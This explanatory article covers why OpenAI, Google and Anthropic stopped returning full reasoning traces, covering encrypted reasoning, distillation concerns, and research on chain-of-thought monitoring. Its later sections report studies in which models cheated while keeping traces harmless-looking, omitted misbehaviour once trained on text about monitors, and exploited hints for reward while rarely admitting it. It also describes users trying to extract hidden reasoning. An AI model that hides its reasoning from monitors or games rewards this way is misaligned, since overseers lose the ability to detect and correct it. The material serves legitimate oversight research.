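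The loss of token probabilities is most serious for research into how training changes a model. Papers that say post-training harms calibration still often cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which plots the model's calibration before and after post-training. Nobody outside a company can make the same two plots for its current commercial models. Stated confidence is a poor replacement because a base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to state it, and post-training changes both how a model states its confidence and what it knows.

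OpenAI's and Anthropic's current APIs add markers to every request that divide the text into messages, so researchers can't isolate the effect of this chat format on a model's calibration. With an open-weight model, they can remove the markers and measure the probabilities again. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format, which might have caused some of the miscalibration. One reason to suspect this is a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, that such models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user.

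## OpenAI's decision to hide the reasoning of o1 and later models

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. They wrote a reasoning trace before each answer, and OpenAI charged callers for the trace as it did for the answer but did not show it to them. OpenAI has never shown the raw traces of its commercial models through the API, and callers can now get only a summary and an encrypted copy.

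### Paying for text that callers can't read

These models were worth buying because of their reasoning. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1-preview solved about 45% of the problems on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students, with one attempt at each, compared with roughly 10% for GPT-4o.

Simon Willison (2024) noted on launch day, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, that the API billed the hidden tokens as output. OpenAI suggested that callers allow for about 25,000 of them on suitable prompts. At the output price of $40 per million tokens that OpenAI lists for Astra in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 25,000 tokens cost $1.

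The API does report how many reasoning tokens the model used. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, in a June 2026 version, gives an example of a response with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. The caller can read only 14% of the output they paid for. If the model reaches the caller's token limit while it is still reasoning, the caller pays but gets no answer.

### OpenAI's three reasons

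OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces. It acknowledged that hiding them had disadvantages. To make up for some of these, it trained the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer, and it showed a summary written by a model. It also published o1-preview's traces for several difficult problems that it had chosen.

OpenAI did not explain what it meant by user experience. *What Is Reasoning* notes that the traces of open models can be long and confusing, so most people using ChatGPT probably prefer a summary. This is a weaker reason for hiding traces in the API, where developers decide what their own users see.

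Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on its reasoning. This reason applies most directly to the API, because a competitor can open an account like anyone else. OpenAI's current guide is more explicit, describing some of its rules on reasoning as safeguards against distillation.

OpenAI hoped to monitor traces for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating the user. It argued that this works only if the model can express its reasoning freely, so OpenAI could not train the trace to follow its policies or to please users. If OpenAI penalised a model in training for writing that it would flatter the user into buying something, the model might stop flattering people or might only stop writing about it, and a monitor would find nothing in either case.

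That is a good reason not to train the trace, but it doesn't require hiding it. Reading a trace afterwards doesn't change what the model wrote, so OpenAI could let researchers read traces and still leave them out of training. OpenAI's additional reason for hiding them was that it did not want to show users an "unaligned chain of thought". A trace that hasn't been trained to follow the company's policies may contain offensive text, or dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer.

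This argument has a stronger version that OpenAI did not spell out. If the public could read every trace, embarrassing ones would cause complaints, and OpenAI would be tempted to train the traces to look better, which would make them less useful for monitoring. But this is mainly a reason to hide traces from the public, and OpenAI could still show them to researchers who agreed to keep them confidential, much as it gave a few outsiders access to GPT-4's base model. Its refusal to show traces to any API customer therefore rests mostly on competitive advantage.

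It is also unclear how much policy training affected the traces. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that integrating its policies into the chain of thought was an effective way to teach the model human values. On OpenAI's harder set of harmful prompts, GPT-4o gave safe answers 71% of the time and o1-preview 93%. The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024), a report on the model's safety, also described models that reason about OpenAI's safety policies before responding. These statements are compatible if OpenAI taught the model to consult the rules in its trace but didn't penalise traces that broke them. Even then, the training would have influenced the traces, and outsiders can't judge how much without reading them.

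OpenAI has since introduced some monitoring of its own. Its guide to GPT-6 says that automated systems look for misalignment in GPT-6 Astra and raise alerts, but doesn't specify whether these systems read the model's reasoning.

### Warnings and objections

Soon after the launch, some users tried to get the models to reveal their reasoning, and OpenAI began sending warnings. Futurism reported that OpenAI's emails accused users of "attempting to circumvent safeguards". Users could lose access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning" for further violations. 80 Level's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models* says this was OpenAI's internal name for o1.

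Particular words seem to have triggered some of the warnings. PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity* describes a user who reported getting one whenever they wrote "reasoning trace" in a prompt. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, got a warning in the chat after instructing the model *not* to tell him anything about its reasoning trace. If OpenAI was matching phrases, it could easily have warned people who had no interest in the hidden text. All three outlets relied on an Ars Technica report and on users' posts, so the number of people who got warnings is unknown.

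Marco Figueroa, who worked at Mozilla, complained publicly after he received one of the emails for trying to jailbreak the model, or get it to break its rules. Security researchers look for weaknesses by trying the same things as attackers, so OpenAI can't easily tell the two apart by their prompts. A researcher who risks losing access to the model has a reason to stop testing it.

Willison's objection was about ordinary software development. He called it "a big step backwards" to hide key details of how a model had handled a complicated prompt. When a prompt with ten instructions produces a wrong answer, the reasoning trace might show which instruction the model misread. Without it, the developer has to change the instructions one at a time and rerun the prompt after each change.

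### Summaries and the exception of gpt-oss

OpenAI began offering fuller summaries in early 2025 but still withheld the traces. API users must request a summary, and their organisation may first have to be verified by OpenAI. Some models offer a concise summary and others a detailed one.

In an example from OpenAI's guide, the caller asks for the capital of France and the model answers, "The capital of France is Paris." The summary of the model's reasoning is more than ten times as long as the answer, and includes the thought that it might be nice to add a hint of the city's charm. The summary is in the first person, so it reads like the model's own reasoning, but the caller can't tell whether that thought appeared in the hidden reasoning or what the summary left out.

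The open-weight gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in August 2025, are an exception because their reasoning traces are readable. Since OpenAI was giving away the models, it could hardly have hidden the traces, and hiding them would have protected little.

OpenAI meant the gpt-oss traces partly for safety research, so it was evidently willing to treat researchers differently from ordinary users. It could make the same distinction for its commercial models, since researchers can't use the gpt-oss traces to explain those models' answers.

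### How encrypted reasoning works

Hiding the trace causes a practical problem when a task takes several requests. Suppose a developer uses a model to find a bug. After reasoning about the code, the model generates a call to fetch another file, and the developer's program sends the file in a new request. Without its earlier reasoning, the model would have to work out again why the file was needed. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* therefore recommends giving the model its previous reasoning to improve results and lower cost.

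The simplest way to do this is to let OpenAI store the conversation. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, and the caller can continue from one by sending its ID. But some customers don't want OpenAI to keep their data. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) promises eligible customers that OpenAI won't retain their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. These customers' own programs have to keep the conversation and send it back each time, including reasoning that they aren't allowed to read.

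OpenAI solves this with encryption. *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, a cryptographer's blog post, explains the idea, which works roughly like this:

1. The caller sends a question, and the model writes its trace and its answer on OpenAI's servers.
2. OpenAI encrypts the trace and returns it with the answer. The caller sees the encrypted trace as a long string of random-looking characters.
3. The caller saves everything in the response, adds the next message or the file that the model asked for, and sends it all back.
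4. OpenAI checks that nobody has altered the encrypted trace, decrypts it, and gives the text to the model along with the rest of the conversation.
5. The model continues from its earlier reasoning, and OpenAI encrypts the new trace in the same way.

The caller never has the key to the encrypted reasoning trace, so only OpenAI can read it. In June 2026, callers who didn't let OpenAI store their conversations still had to request the trace. By November, the API returned it to them by default.

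The cryptographer thought that OpenAI and Anthropic, which uses a similar system, should manage their keys better, arguing in the post that if reasoning is worth encrypting, an encrypted trace from one session or account should not work in another.

### A setting that controls reasoning without showing it

OpenAI states that it does not return the text of the reasoning, although the title of a thread on its developer forum, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, could give the impression that it had started to. The "reasoning.content" in the title is a slip for "reasoning.context", the setting discussed in the thread, which controls whether the model can use its reasoning from earlier turns. With "current_turn" the model can use only the reasoning from the current turn, and with "all_turns" it can also use what is available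 from earlier ones. The API's response includes the name of the option that the model used.

The API's technical specification includes an optional field for readable reasoning, so a response without reasoning text is still valid. Another forum thread, *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, reproduces part of the specification, which describes the field's contents as "The reasoning text from the model." The field may exist for models such as gpt-oss, since other companies can offer open models through an API with the same format.

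The setting matters to researchers because OpenAI has changed its default. Models before GPT-5.6 normally did not use their reasoning from earlier turns. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, the GPT-5.6 models use it by default whenever it is available, and OpenAI lists the same function for GPT-6.

Suppose a researcher studies whether a model gives in when a user keeps disagreeing with it. An older model's fifth answer depended on the visible conversation and the reasoning in that turn. GPT-5.6's fifth answer may also depend on its reasoning from the four earlier turns, which nobody outside OpenAI can read. The researcher can avoid this by choosing "current_turn", but the model may then behave differently than it does for customers who use the default.

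### Rules for reusing hidden reasoning

OpenAI also limits which encrypted traces a model accepts. The API removes any trace that breaks these rules, and the model continues without it. The rules became stricter with GPT-6.2, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026 according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

| What the caller does | Models on which the API removes the trace |
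|---|---|
| Switches to another model family or a less capable model | not limited to GPT-6.2 |
| Uses a trace from another organisation | not limited to GPT-6.2 |
| Changes the identifier of the end user | GPT-6.2 and later |
| Edits or inserts text earlier in the conversation | GPT-6.2 and later |

These rules provide much of what the cryptographer asked for, and they make it harder for a competitor to collect and use traces on a large scale. They also hinder some experiments. A team can publish a conversation with its encrypted traces, but another laboratory can't continue it from the same point, because the API would remove the traces.

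The rule against editing affects a common kind of test. Suppose a model is working as a financial assistant and receives data from a program showing that an account holds $100. A researcher might change the figure to $10,000 and rerun the rest of the conversation to see whether the model takes more risks. On GPT-6.2, the API would remove any reasoning after the edited figure. The two runs would then differ both in the balance and in whether the model had its earlier reasoning, so the researcher couldn't tell which difference had changed its behaviour.

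The API's response gives the reason for each removal, so a careful researcher would notice the problem. One solution is to leave the earlier reasoning out of both runs. This would make the comparison fair, but it would test the model without reasoning it normally has when working for a customer.

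## How Google and Anthropic stopped showing full reasoning

Google and Anthropic both let users read full reasoning traces at first, but had switched to summaries by the end of May 2025. Since April 2026, Anthropic's new models have returned no readable reasoning unless the caller asks for a summary.

| Date | Model | Reasoning text the API returned |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | full trace, on request |
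| 31 January 2025 at the latest | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | none |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | full trace, except for some harmful passages |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | summary, on request |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | summary |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | none by default, summary on request |

### Gemini's traces, from the API to AI Studio to summaries

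Google announced Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, its first reasoning model, in December 2024 and updated it on 21 January 2025, according to 9to5Google (2025). Anyone could read the model's reasoning in AI Studio, the website where developers try out Google's models. A late January version of Google's developer guide, *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking*, describes a setting called "include_thoughts" that made the API return the reasoning too.

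The setting soon stopped working. On 31 January, Deshpande (2025) reported in *Thoughts are missing (CoT not included anymore)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that 100 queries had produced no traces. A Google employee in the thread promised to look into the problem, then wrote that Google had decided to show thoughts only in AI Studio. Developers could still read traces there one at a time, but researchers could no longer collect thousands of them with a program.

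In May 2025 Google replaced the full reasoning traces in AI Studio with summaries. It also began returning summaries through the API, starting with preview versions of Gemini 2.5, so API users could see more of the reasoning than before.

The complaints came mostly from AI Studio users. By September 2025 their main forum thread, *Massive Regression*, had 105 replies and about 8,000 views. One user had relied on the full traces to steer the model, diagnose poor responses, and learn from its reasoning. VentureBeat quoted a developer who now had to guess why the model had failed and got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it. Another said the traces had helped enormously in tuning agents, which carry out many steps in sequence.

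Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied in *Massive Regression* that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app, so summaries made a better product there. He called the change "purely cosmetic" because the model still reasoned in full. The change didn't affect the model's answers, but it did affect developers who needed to know how the model reached them. Kilpatrick agreed that developers had good uses for the full text and said bringing it back to AI Studio was "something we can explore". He could also imagine raw thoughts becoming a critical requirement for all AI systems as models do more of their work while reasoning.

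Another Google employee conceded in *Massive Regression* that the summaries lacked the depth needed for debugging. A product manager for the Gemini API promised earlier notice of such changes and said that Google had weighed many pros and cons, but didn't list them. None of these employees mentioned competitors. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, offered that explanation to VentureBeat, saying that a rival could use the traces to train a cheaper copy of the model.

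Google had not restored full traces to the API by September 2026. Google's guide *Gemini thinking* says that the API returns only the final output by default and adds a summary on request. Some responses lack a summary even when one is requested, for example when the model has barely reasoned. Google still charges for the full trace. In the guide's example, the model used 297 tokens for reasoning and 171 for the answer, so the hidden reasoning made up 63% of the billed output.

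### Why Anthropic showed Claude's reasoning, and what worried it

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with a reasoning trace, on 24 February 2025, after Google had removed traces from its API. Anthropic chose to show the raw trace. Its *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) explained that a visible trace makes answers easier to understand and check. Anthropic's alignment researchers had also used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answer to spot possible deception, and many people found the traces fascinating to read.

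From the start, Anthropic made an exception for potentially harmful material, such as passages on weapons or cyber attacks. It encrypted that part of the trace and told the user that the rest of the reasoning was not available. It still let the model write such passages because the model might need them to reach a harmless answer.

The same announcement listed several concerns about visible traces. Anthropic had not trained the trace to have Claude's usual character, so it could seem cold, and it sometimes contained half-finished or wrong ideas. Anthropic also didn't know whether the trace accurately showed what was happening in the model. People might use the trace to learn how to get past Claude's safeguards. Anthropic's last concern, which it called much more speculative, was that if a model learned in training that others would see its thoughts, it might start to think less predictably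 or hide some of them.

The concern about safeguards is a good reason to restrict who can read a trace. The speculative concern is a weaker reason, because Anthropic's staff and monitoring systems would still read traces hidden from customers. A model that learned to hide its thoughts from readers in general could hide them from Anthropic too.

Anthropic expected both concerns to grow as models became more capable. It described the visible traces as a research preview and said it would reconsider whether to show them in future releases. It didn't mention competitors copying Claude.

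### Summaries, then empty blocks

Three months later, Anthropic introduced summaries with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. At launch, it presented them as a way to shorten long reasoning traces, which a smaller model would condense. Anthropic said this was necessary only about 5% of the time because most traces were short enough to display in full.

By October 2025, Anthropic's documentation gave a different reason, which was that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse". Anthropic did not specify the misuse, and the phrase could cover both attempts to get past safeguards and attempts to copy the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full trace, and customers who needed full traces from a Claude 4 model could contact the sales team.

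Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, by default returned a reasoning block with an empty text field. A developer in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* listed this among three changes that break a program if its owner changes only the model's name. Callers could get a summary of the reasoning by changing the "display" setting. Simon Willison added support for this to his command-line tool the day the model was released, as he noted in *llm-anthropic 0.25* (2026).

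*Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to this function, gives speed as the reason for the empty blocks, because the answer starts to arrive sooner when the server doesn't have to send the reasoning first. The caller still pays for the whole trace. Speed explains why a company might offer the option, and probably why it suits most customers as a default, but not why callers can't choose to wait for the full text. For that restriction, the guide repeats the phrase about misuse. As of November 2026, no display setting returned the raw trace.

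An empty block could mislead a researcher who compares how much Claude reasons about easy and hard questions by counting the words in each trace. On Opus 4.7, the researcher's script would run without an error and report zero words for every question. Billed tokens are a better measure, even when the API returns a summary, because the summary's length doesn't show the length of the full trace.

The summaries have also changed. For Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models that return summaries, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest, which Anthropic says is useful for improving prompts. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, summarisation starts from the first token. A separate model writes the summaries, so odd wording may come from that model rather than the one under study.

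In September 2026 Anthropic began returning empty blocks for some text that isn't reasoning. When Claude works as an agent, it often writes a short note between actions, such as what it just found and what it will do next. Opus 5 returned these notes as ordinary text. Opus 5.5 puts them in reasoning blocks, which are empty by default, so Anthropic warned that an application that shows the notes to its users "goes quiet" until the developer changes a setting. Even then, the caller receives only a summary of each note. If the caller chooses the setting that summarises both notes and reasoning, it can't tell which is which.

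Withholding the full reasoning makes it harder to find out later why an agent did something. McCanna, who uses Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, complained that its local files contain no readable record of the reasoning behind a session. A user can log the inputs, outputs and the agent's actions, but has to infer the reasoning.

On Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and several other models, the API may also refuse a request that tries to get the model's internal reasoning into the answer. It labels such refusals "reasoning_extraction", which is clearer than the warning emails OpenAI sent to o1 users in 2024 because the caller learns which rule blocked the request.

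### Tying a trace to a model and a conversation

Like OpenAI, Anthropic returns an encrypted copy of the full trace for the caller to send back with the next request. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic limited where this copy can be used.

The first limit is on which models can read the encrypted reasoning. Fable 5.1 can read reasoning from Opus 5 and earlier models, but when Fable 5.1 came out, its sister model Mythos 5.1 was the only other model on sale that could read Fable 5.1's reasoning. If a customer moves a conversation from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5, the API removes the reasoning and Opus 5 has to reason through the problem again. Similarly, Opus 5.5's reasoning carries over only to certain Fable and Mythos models.

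The second limit is that the API checks whether the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message are the same as when the model wrote the trace. If the caller has changed any of them, the request can fail. On Fable 5.1, the caller can instead have the API drop the affected reasoning and all the reasoning after it.

A researcher who edits an early message to test its effect on a later decision therefore has the same problem as on GPT-6.2. On Fable 5.1, however, Anthropic enforces the check by default only for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. For older accounts, it records the mismatch and lets the request through, so the same code could run for one laboratory and return an error for another with a newer account. Anthropic plans to enforce the check for every account on future models.

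Anthropic's guides explain these rules in detail but not their purpose. The one-way rule may be meant to stop people from using an older model with weaker safeguards to reveal a newer one's reasoning. The check on the conversation also encourages developers to leave earlier messages unchanged, which makes caching cheaper. But caching alone wouldn't require an error, since customers who edit their messages just pay more.

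### What a copy learns from a trace

The reason that Google and Anthropic didn't give at the time is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the usual form, the student learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's text, and p is the probability the student gives each token. If the teacher's text is only a short answer, the sum has very few terms. If it includes the trace, the sum can have thousands, and the student learns to produce the steps that lead to the answer.

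Anthropic's guide uses the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, which is 21, as an example. A student model trained on "21" alone learns almost nothing about how to solve similar problems. In the reasoning, Claude divides 1071 by 462 and gets a remainder of 147, divides 462 by 147 and gets a remainder of 21, and finds that 21 divides 147 exactly. A student can apply the same steps to other numbers. However, Claude's visible answer also names and explains the method, so hiding the reasoning would protect very little here. Traces are worth more on hard problems, where the model tries several approaches and the answer presents only the one that worked.

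DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed how well this works in January 2025, when it published the weights of its reasoning model R1. It also trained six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. It did not then train these smaller models with reinforcement learning. The table gives some of DeepSeek's results on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, with one attempt per problem.

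| Model | Further training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | R1's outputs | 28.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | R1's outputs | 55.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | R1's outputs | 72.6% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | its own reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| R1, 671 billion parameters | (the teacher) | 79.8% |

The two rows for the 32-billion-parameter model matter most to a company deciding whether to hide its traces. The model scored 25 points higher when trained to imitate R1 than when it learned by trial and error, and DeepSeek noted that imitation also took much less computing. The exam has only 30 problems, so a difference of a few points means little, but a 25-point gap is too large to dismiss.

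Copying a model's reasoning may take far fewer examples than DeepSeek used. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions with traces from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, collected through Google's API while it still returned them. The model's score on the same exam rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or 56.7% when they made it reason for longer. *s1* came out at the end of January 2025, just as developers noticed that the traces had gone. Nothing suggests that it caused Google's decision, but it shows that a few weeks of access were enough to collect traces that could improve another model.

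### Would summaries or answers do as well?

Training on answers with some explanation works better than training on answers alone. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) had a large Google model write a short justification for each answer, then trained small models to produce both. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a small model trained with justifications on an eighth of the examples beat one trained on all the examples with answers only. The justifications were a sentence or two long, closer in length to today's reasoning summaries than to full traces. But the tasks were much easier than those people use reasoning models for.

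Experiments on damaged traces give some idea of what a summary leaves out. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model on about 17,000 long traces and then varied them. The model's accuracy fell by only 3.2 points when the traces ended in wrong answers, but much further when the researchers deleted steps or shuffled their order. VentureBeat also mentioned several experiments in which models learned to solve problems just as well from false traces with correct results as from carefully selected ones.

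These results suggest that students mainly learn how to approach a problem, such as when to check a step or start again, and that individual facts in the trace matter less. A summary leaves out most of the steps, so a student should learn much less from it than from the full trace. It could still help someone copying the model more than the answer alone, as the short justifications did. This is an inference from open models, because a fair comparison on Claude or Gemini would require their full traces.

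Hiding the trace also doesn't protect abilities that are visible in the output. A coding agent's value lies largely in which files it opens, which commands it runs and what code it writes. The customer has to receive these for the product to work, and a competitor can train on them.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation of their models. In a memo to a US House committee, OpenAI said that DeepSeek was continuing to train on the outputs of American models, and that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Google's threat intelligence team described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The team did not say who was responsible, but said that Google's systems had detected the campaign in real time and protected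 the reasoning traces.

Anthropic gave the most detail, accusing three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
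| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, tool use, coding, computer use |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, tool use |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, data attached to the requests and information from other firms. In Moonshot's case, it said these data matched the public profiles of senior staff. The accusation may be true, but outsiders can't check who sent the requests or whether the companies trained on the replies, because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic also used the case to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment.

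In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told federal agencies in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. He said the government would share information with American AI companies and look at ways to hold the foreign entities accountable. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the allegation.

If Anthropic's account is right, showing only summaries of Claude's reasoning did not stop the copying, because its current models had already done so for months. Judging by the listed targets, most of the 16 million exchanges were aimed at coding and tool use, where the useful material is in the visible output. DeepSeek, which Anthropic says was after reasoning, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges. DeepSeek's share is still 150 times the number of examples Muennighoff and colleagues used,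 though theirs came with full traces.

Hiding the traces probably makes copying slower and less effective, and attempts to get the models to reveal them suggest that some people think the full text is worth the effort. The companies' newer rules, such as Anthropic's refusals and its limits on encrypted reasoning, protect the traces better than summaries alone, but they can't protect the answers that customers pay for.

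### Companies that still publish traces

Hiding a trace is also less useful when a competitor can get similar ones elsewhere. VentureBeat named DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B as alternatives for businesses that wanted to see a model's full reasoning. Both have public weights and readable traces, as do OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Olmo 3 Think. DeepSeek's own API returned R1's trace with the answer, and its licence explicitly allows distillation from the outputs.

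A company that wants to teach a small model to reason can therefore start with these traces legally and cheaply. Google and Anthropic are protecting their best models' lead over the best open ones. A hidden Claude trace is worth little to someone trying to copy the model if open models have caught up on that task, as they might in school mathematics, but it may be worth a great deal if only the most advanced closed models can do the task.

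Open traces can be hard to read. Kambhampati said that R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" on a simple planning problem, and offered the cynical explanation that OpenAI hid its traces because people would notice how incoherent they were. Such a trace may confuse a customer and still be good training data, since a student model can learn from it even if some statements are false or make no sense. A company could therefore have honest product reasons for showing most users a summary and commercial reasons for refusing the full text to the few who ask for it.

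## Research on reasoning when the full trace is hidden

Researchers read reasoning traces to learn why a model gave an answer, and to catch models that cheat or hide something. They also run experiments to test how much the traces reveal. Outsiders can't fully carry out most of these experiments on current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which return at most a summary of the trace.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

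A trace is faithful if it shows the reasoning that produced the answer. It is monitorable if a reader, usually another model, can use it to detect a particular kind of behaviour, such as cheating on a test.

A trace can be unfaithful and still monitorable. Suppose a model multiplies two numbers using an internal shortcut but writes out the standard school method. It then writes that it will copy the other answers from a file it was told not to open. A monitor reading the trace would catch the cheating even though the trace misrepresents the multiplication.

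*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, gives two reasons why traces may reveal misbehaviour. A model may need to write down its reasoning to finish a hard task, or it may tend to write it down even when it doesn't need to.

Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, which limits how much sequential reasoning they can do without writing it down. To produce a token, a Transformer passes information through its layers in order, and nothing flows back from a later layer to an earlier one. A model with 100 layers can therefore do only about 100 steps in sequence before it writes a token. For a longer calculation, it has to write intermediate results into the trace and read them again. Some of the reasoning must then appear as text, but the model could use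 words in a way that people can't decode, or write down the harmless parts and do the incriminating part internally.

The tendency is less dependable because training can change it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites several examples. When Baker and colleagues penalised bad reasoning in the trace during training, the model still cheated but its traces looked harmless. Haskins and colleagues trained models only on documents that described a monitor, and the models learned to leave their misbehaviour out of the trace.

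### The hint experiment

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models admitted to using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports these figures and describes his own version of the experiment, which he ran on R1 and 11 other models. It has four steps:

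1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model has switched to the answer in the hint.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint, and calculate the share of the kept cases in which it does.

Suppose a model answers B, then switches to C when the prompt adds a hint that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If its trace gives scientific reasons for C but omits the hint, the case counts as unfaithful. Step 3 is necessary because omitting a hint is not unfaithful if the hint didn't affect the answer.

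Young used 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and kept 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the hint. The table shows how often the models acknowledged each kind of hint.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged in the trace |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
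| Tags in the prompt give this as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

The models were more open about breaking rules than about giving in to social pressure. This is mildly encouraging for monitoring, since people who read traces to catch cheating care more about the use of a stolen answer key than about deference to a professor.

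Young's rate for R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and that the R1 he reached through OpenRouter may have changed. The choice of judge alone can make a large difference. When Young searched for telling phrases and had a panel of three models decide the unclear cases, the rate for the professor hint was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A model may write "the professor thinks C, but let me check" and then give its own argument for C. That trace contains a telling phrase, but a stricter judge may not count it as an acknowledgement that the model relied on the professor. The 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore can't be compared with a rate from another paper unless both used the same hints and the same judge.

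The hints were also very easy to use. A model can copy "C" from a prompt without needing to write down any reasoning. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also looked at clues that a model could use only by working through them in its trace. In those cases the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that the model had used the clue. The low rates in the hint experiment are therefore a poor guide to whether a model could keep a complicated plan out of its trace.

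Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. A model could therefore learn to cheat during training while its developer sees almost no sign of it in the traces.

### What a summary does to these experiments

Chen and colleagues worked at Anthropic, but outsiders could have run the same test because Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace. On GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, an outsider can still do the first three steps, which need only the answers, but the fourth fails because the outsider sees only a summary of the trace. If the summary mentions the professor, the model very probably did too, but if it doesn't, the outsider can't tell whether the model or the summariser left the professor out.

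Suppose one model acknowledges 80% of hints and its summariser keeps half of those passages, while another acknowledges 40% and its summariser keeps them all. A researcher who sees only the summaries would measure 40% for both. This measured rate is a lower limit, and the true rate could be far higher.

Reading the final answer instead of the trace doesn't help much. Young counted how often keywords from the hint appeared in the trace and in the answer, which is a cruder measure than his judge.

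| Model | Hint mentioned in the trace | Hint mentioned in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Average of all 12 models | about 87.5% | about 28.6% |

Anyone who saw only gpt-oss-120b's answers would conclude that it never acknowledged using a hint. Young infers that models suppress this acknowledgement in their answers. That inference may be too strong, since the prompt asked for a single choice and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

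It is less clear what a summary omits. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that the hidden reasoning was more detailed than the summaries callers see. This doesn't show that the missing detail matters, because a summariser could cut most of a trace and still keep every sentence a monitor needs. OpenAI, Google or Anthropic could test whether it matters by running the hint experiment on each trace and on its summary. Outsiders could run a similar test with gpt-oss and their own summariser, but that summariser might not omit the same things as OpenAI's.

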